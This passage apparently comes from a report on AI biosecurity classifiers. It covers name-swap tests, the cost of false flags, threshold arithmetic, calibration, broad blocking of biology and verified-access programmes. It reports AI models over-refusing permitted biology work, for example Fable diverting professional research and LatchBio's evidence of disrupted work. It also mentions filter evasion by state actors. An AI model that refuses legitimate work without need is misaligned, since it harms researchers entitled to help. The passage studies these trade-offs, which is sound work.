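The classifier flags 22% of the Ebola versions and 4% of the others, so the name adds 18 percentage points to the false-positive rate. The two versions got different results in 40 pairs, and in 38 of those the classifier flagged only the Ebola version. If the name had no effect, the 40 pairs should split about evenly, and a split of 38 to 2 would almost never happen by chance. A keyword filter with "Ebola" on its list would make the same mistake much more often, flagging all 200 Ebola versions and none of the others.

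Weidener and colleagues ran a similar test with matched prompts. Changing a human protein to one from a borderline pathogen raised Grok 4.20's refusal rate from 3% to 54% and Opus 4.6's from 33% to 92%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate barely changed, from 4% to 3%. The name affects how often Grok and Opus refuse, but that is not necessarily a mistake, because the target can change the risk of a protein design task. A name swap gives the clearest evidence of error when the task is harmless whichever name is used, as with patient leaflets, disease history and vaccination schedules.

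The Claude models responded to more than names. When the targets were human proteins, the four models together refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. A filter that looked only for pathogen names would have refused none of these requests. The models also refused 35% of borderline requests to write analysis scripts, but 100% of borderline requests for every other kind of task. These differences suggest that the models are sensitive to what the user wants done, though Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that words describing the task could act as keywords too. Testing that would require paraphrasing the task while keeping its meaning and the target the same.

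A tester should also keep the name the same and change the task from a harmless one to one that the developer's rules restrict. Otherwise, a classifier that never flags anything would pass the name-swap test. Llama 3.3 70B refused almost none of Weidener and colleagues' prompts, whatever the target.

Each prompt should go into a new conversation. Anthropic warns that Fable can switch to the weaker model again if an earlier flagged request is still in the conversation. If a tester sent the Ebola version and then the other version in the same conversation, the name "Ebola" could cause both to be flagged. Repeating each prompt helps separate the effect of the name from ordinary variation between runs.

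Testing many disease names, including an invented one, also helps. If the classifier flags the invented name about as often as Ebola, it may be reacting to unfamiliar medical terms instead of known dangers. Developers can add the wrongly flagged versions to the training data with a harmless label, but they should keep some names out of training for the next test. Otherwise, the test could miss that the classifier has learned only that Ebola can appear in a harmless request and still flags the same request about anthrax.

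## Counting the cost of false positives and setting the threshold

A false-positive rate gives every mistaken flag equal weight, however much harm it does. If a chatbot wrongly flags a request for a patient leaflet about Ebola and a weaker model writes the leaflet instead, the user may lose nothing. A wrong flag on a grant can stop a laboratory's work for a year. Anyone who sets a threshold therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how much harm each kind of error would do where the filter will be used.

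### Who pays for a wrong flag

| What the flag does | Who pays | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a document from training data | Later users of the model | Scores on specialist biology with and without the filter |
| Refuses a request or sends it to a weaker model | The person asking | Success on the same tasks with safeguards on and off |
| Stops an automated workflow | The team running it | Share of runs that finish, and hours lost |
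| Sends a text to a reviewer | The reviewer's employer | Minutes per flag |
| Puts a research project on hold | Scientists, funders and perhaps patients | Months lost by projects that reviewers later clear |

The second row is hard for outsiders to measure because they can't switch off a company's safeguards, but one pair of models gives a rough idea. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. This 0.7-point loss is an average over the whole test, so the loss in biology could be much larger. If a tenth of the tasks were in biology and the whole loss fell on them, the biology score would drop by seven points.

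In the same results, users lose much less from a downgraded answer than from a refusal. Opus 5.5, a weaker model, scored 58.7%. Falling back to a model of that strength would lose a user about 17 points on an average task, whereas a refusal would lose all 75. Fable's actual fallback is the older Opus 5, so the true loss is probably larger than 17 points.

Automated workflows can fail often even when the false-positive rate is low. Suppose a program sends a model 200 harmless requests in a row, each with a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, and stops at the first flag. If the flags are independent, the program finishes about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). At a 0.1% rate it finishes about 82% of the time, and finishing 95% of the time requires a rate of about one in 3,900.

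A fallback keeps the program running, but the results then come from two models. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a vendor's guide to these models, recommends that researchers record the exact model, the time and every fallback. Without that record, nobody could tell later whether a strange result came from the biology or from the change of model.

### What each tool costs to use

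A keyword filter costs almost nothing to run, but someone has to review its flags. In an example with invented numbers, a service receives 200,000 biology requests a month, 100 of them hazardous, and staff review every flag. A keyword filter and a learned classifier each catch 90% of the hazardous requests, but the filter wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones and the classifier 1%. A reviewer needs three minutes for a keyword flag, because the software highlights the matching words, and six minutes for a classifier flag. Reviewers cost $60 an hour.

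| | Keyword filter | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous requests flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 39,980 | 1,999 |
| Review time | 2,004 hours | 209 hours |
| Cost of review | $120,210 | $12,534 |
| Computing, at $0.001 per request for the classifier | Almost nothing | $200 |
| Total cost per hazardous request found | $1,336 | $141 |

If each reviewer works 150 hours a month, the keyword filter needs 13 or 14 full-time reviewers and the classifier needs one or two. The classifier would still be cheaper if its computing cost were a hundred times higher. If the system refuses flagged requests without review, the company saves the cost of review, but 39,980 harmless requests a month go unanswered with the keyword filter, or 1,999 with the classifier.

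Keyword flags are easier to dispute because the user can object to a particular word. A classifier gives a score, and a user can say little against a score of 0.03 except that the request was harmless. Correcting the classifier is also slow. Anthropic spent several weeks on its August update.

The average cost of finding a hazardous request can seem acceptable even when the extra ones found by lowering the threshold cost too much. Suppose the service lowers the classifier's threshold, which raises recall from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%. Reviewing all the flags now costs $637 per hazardous request found. But the change added 8,001 flags, and only five of them were hazardous, so finding those five cost about $9,600 each.

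### From two costs to a threshold

Whether $9,600 is too much depends on the cost of a false negative. Comparing the costs of the two errors for a single text gives a rule for setting the threshold. Let p be the probability that the text is hazardous, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

- Flagging the text costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p.
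- Passing it costs p × C_FN on average.

Flagging is cheaper when p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP. Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, so the rule is to flag when:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false flag, the threshold is 1 / 100, or 1%. The rule also works backwards. A developer who uses a threshold t is acting as if a miss cost (1 − t) / t times as much as a false positive:

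| Threshold | Used by | Implied cost of a miss, relative to a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0105 | O'Brien and colleagues | 94 times |
| 0.5 | O'Brien and colleagues, as an alternative | The same |
| 0.939 | Chen and colleagues | About one-fifteenth |

A classifier's score need not be a probability, so the last row does not necessarily mean that researchers at Anthropic thought it 15 times worse to delete a harmless document than to leave information about weapons in the training data. It is very unlikely that they did.

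A keyword filter produces no score to compare with the threshold, but the precision of its flags can be used instead. If 11% of the web documents flagged by O'Brien and colleagues' list contained proxy knowledge, deleting all the flagged documents was worthwhile only if keeping one with proxy knowledge would do more than about eight times as much harm as losing a harmless one (0.89 / 0.11).

The rule changes when a flag leads to a review, because the review costs the same whether or not the text is hazardous. If a review costs r, a miss costs C_FN, and the reviewer always decides correctly, it is worth reviewing any text whose probability p of being hazardous is greater than r / C_FN. If a review costs $6 and a miss costs $10,000, any text with more than a 0.06% chance of being hazardous is worth reviewing.

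### Why the scores have to be calibrated

The rule works only if the classifier's scores can be treated as probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 1% of the texts with scores near 0.01 are hazardous. A classifier can rank texts very well without being calibrated.

One common cause is a difference between the training data and the text that the classifier screens. About 34% of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues used to train their classifier were hazardous, compared with perhaps 11% of the web pages that reached it in use. A classifier calibrated on the first mixture will give scores that are too high on the second. The correction uses odds, which are p / (1 − p):

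Corrected odds = odds of the score × (odds of a hazard in the new collection / odds in the training data)

For a score of 0.0105, this gives 0.0106 × (0.124 / 0.517) = 0.0025. The text has about a 0.25% chance of being hazardous, and the threshold implies that a miss is about 390 times as bad as a false positive, rather than 94 times. A threshold of 0.5 would imply a ratio of about four instead of one. The correction assumes that hazardous texts in one collection resemble those in the other, and that the same holds for harmless texts. This is only roughly true of papers and web pages.

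The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* can also understate the risk of long documents, because it judges a document by its highest-scoring chunk. If a document has ten chunks, each with an independent 1% chance of being hazardous, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one of them is, but the document's score is still 0.01.

To check calibration near a threshold of 0.01, a developer can have experts label 1,000 texts with scores around that value. If ten are hazardous, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the implied cost ratio could be from about 55 to 200. If the scores are wrong, the developer can fit a curve that converts them to observed frequencies without changing the ranking of the texts.

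A developer can also choose a threshold without probabilities by adding up the cost of errors at each possible threshold on a labelled test set, adjusted to the base rate of real traffic, and picking the one with the lowest total. Suppose the system in the example with 200,000 biology requests automatically refuses those it flags. Lowering the threshold prevents five misses but adds 7,996 wrongful refusals, so it is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about 1,600 times as much as a wrongful refusal.

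### When a flag stops a research project

Flags on grants are among the most expensive. In May 2025, a White House executive order told officials to tighten oversight of dangerous gain-of-function research and to write guidance on suspending federal money for it. GAO reports that in June 2025, NIH suspended funding for such projects until a new policy was in place. A tuberculosis project at Berkeley was among those that NIH ordered to stop that year. A laboratory loses the same amount whether a person or a program flagged its project, so the case is evidence of what a flag costs but not of how well keyword filters work.

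The order was a false positive only if the project turns out not to be dangerous. Reviewers have some reason to check, because tuberculosis research often involves drug resistance. About 20 of the suspended projects concern tuberculosis. If all of them are harmless and each lost the 13 months between the suspension and the new policy, together they lost about 260 months of research, plus any time lost to the continuing holds.

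A funder should flag projects more readily when a flag causes a shorter delay. If the harm from a wrong flag is proportional to the delay, the 90-day review that the new policy aims for does less than a quarter as much harm as a 13-month halt. By the threshold rule, a funder that would halt a project for 13 months at a 4% chance of danger should be willing to review one for 90 days at about 1%.

Nobody has a good estimate of the value of delayed pathogen research. GAO searched the literature from 2019 to 2024, found 11 relevant publications and interviewed eight experts. It found broad agreement that research which makes pathogens more dangerous carries risks, but not on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. Even a long delay may therefore do patients little harm in some projects and a great deal in others.

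Outsiders also have trouble counting false positives. In January 2026, GAO reported that HHS, NIH's parent department, told other federal bodies how many projects involved certain higher-risk pathogens and how it had reduced the risks, but did not share this more widely. GAO recommended publishing key information about the reviews. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it would work towards transparency.

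### The argument over broad blocking

The case for blocking nearly all biology, as Fable 5 did at launch, rests on the size of C_FN. A missed request will almost never lead to an attack, so its expected cost is a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. Take the same 200,000 biology requests, in which the average request has a 0.05% chance of being hazardous. Suppose that a wrongful block costs a user $1 and an attack would cost $1 trillion:

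| Chance that a missed hazardous request leads to an attack | Expected cost of a miss | Threshold | Average biology request |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $1 million | 0.0001% | Blocked |
| One in a billion | $1,000 | 0.1% | Answered |

Whether to block all biology questions or answer most of them depends on a number that nobody can measure, so people who agree about how well a classifier works can still disagree completely about where to set its threshold.

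Anthropic argues that the number is high enough to worry about. In its assessments, it found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. It also cites the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judge that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December and August in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic does not take the five cases as a sign that an attack is imminent, and it admits that intent is hard to judge. The same article cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, which measures their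 concern rather than the risk itself. Of those surveyed, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will within two to three years.

The other argument for broad blocking is that it allowed an earlier release. Biologists would have had to wait for the model either way, so they lost little while everyone else gained. This is a good argument for the first few months, but it gets weaker after that, because a better classifier might have been ready by then. Fable 5.2 still diverts professional biology five months after the first launch.

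LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* argues that models that refuse first disrupt legitimate work and reduce researchers' trust in AI tools. It quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who calls the daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering "one of frustration". American Wetware helped build the benchmark, so Boyle is an interested party, but OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

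A wrongful block that delays a treatment could cost far more than $1. In the example where a miss costs $1 million, blocking the average biology request is no longer worthwhile once a wrongful block costs more than about $500. A student with a homework question would lose far less than that, but a drug developer who loses a day's work could easily lose more. A small chance of delaying an important medicine also adds to the expected cost of a wrongful block, just as a small chance of an attack adds to the expected cost of a miss. Anthropic accepts that the benefits are large and responds by giving professionals separate access.

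LatchBio's second objection is that the blocking doesn't work well, since many concealed hazards still get through. If a flag prevents only a share s of the harm, the threshold becomes C_FP / (C_FP + s × C_FN). If a miss costs $1 million and a false positive costs $1, broad blocking is worthwhile even if it prevents only 1% of the harm, because the threshold rises to 0.01%, still below 0.05%. With smaller estimates of the harm, or larger estimates of the cost to researchers, poor protection can mean that broad blocking is no longer worthwhile.

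Users may also move to less guarded models, which would lower s further. The BioTIER results show that such models exist, but refusal tests do not measure how many biologists have switched, or whether people with bad intentions have. Blocking can still reduce the help an attacker gets by pushing them to a weaker model, as long as the least guarded models remain well behind the best ones.

### Fallbacks, reasons and appeals

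A fallback model reduces the cost of each wrong flag, so the threshold rule justifies flagging more text. If an answer from a weaker model cuts that cost from $10 to $2, and a miss costs far more than either, the threshold should fall to about a fifth of its previous value. The system then diverts users to the fallback more often. Professional biologists may get little benefit, because the fallback is deliberately weak at the tasks they need.

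A notice that names the restricted subject, such as toxicology, helps users like pharmacists decide whether to rephrase the question, appeal or apply for special access. Developers have a reason to leave out some detail, since an exact explanation would also help people trying to get round the filter.

Appeals correct individual mistakes and provide harmless examples for retraining, but they are a poor way to estimate the false-positive rate. If 5% of the 1,999 people wrongly flagged in the earlier example complain, the developer will learn of about 100 errors. The complaints will probably come mostly from professionals with a lot at stake, and rarely from students who closed the window.

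### Verified access

Verification gives the system information that isn't in the text. The same virology question might have a 0.2% chance of being hazardous when it comes from an anonymous account and 0.002% when it comes from a vetted vaccine laboratory. At a threshold of 0.1%, the system would block the anonymous account's question and answer the laboratory's. According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic's report on the five cases also concluded that safeguards will need evidence about accounts and institutions, along with stored data for detecting misuse.

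Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved users access to the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology. Anthropic developed its access programme for Mythos 5.1 with the US government, and in September it had not yet opened enrolment to scientists generally. Life science researchers can now apply.

Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor safety, which could be a problem for organisations that handle patient records or trade secrets. It plans a system that will monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, the stated exception for Mythos 5.2 covers only eligible cybersecurity customers who already have an agreement that Anthropic won't store their data.

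OpenAI has separate access routes for its specialist biology model and its general models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the general models. An applicant must prove its identity and show that the research fits the institution's mission. Approved uses can include vaccine and drug development, clinical work, biosafety and supervised teaching. OpenAI also asks about channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who oversees access. The customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund at its sole discretion, so a customer has little ground for an appeal.

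The specialist model, GPT-Rosalind, became available to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11, with published prices from October 5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Organisations with business agreements can request access, but only approved users get it, and buying a subscription is not enough (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). OpenAI also sponsors access for trusted developers of tools that prepare for biological threats (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

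These schemes replace many short interruptions with one long application. Suppose an application takes 20 hours of staff time and each wrong flag takes 15 minutes to deal with. The application must prevent 80 wrong flags to save as much time as it took. A busy virology group might get that many in a week, but a school teacher never would. Independent researchers and very small companies are worse off, because they may get many wrong flags and have no institution to vouch for them.

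Verification also produces false negatives. Anthropic's threat report, as quoted by Bettelheim and Owens, links significant dual-use research to state actors "who routinely evade our access controls". A state laboratory could pass verification because it can have real scientists, a real address and a plausible research plan. A developer therefore still has to monitor approved accounts, and a legitimate virologist with full access may occasionally be flagged.
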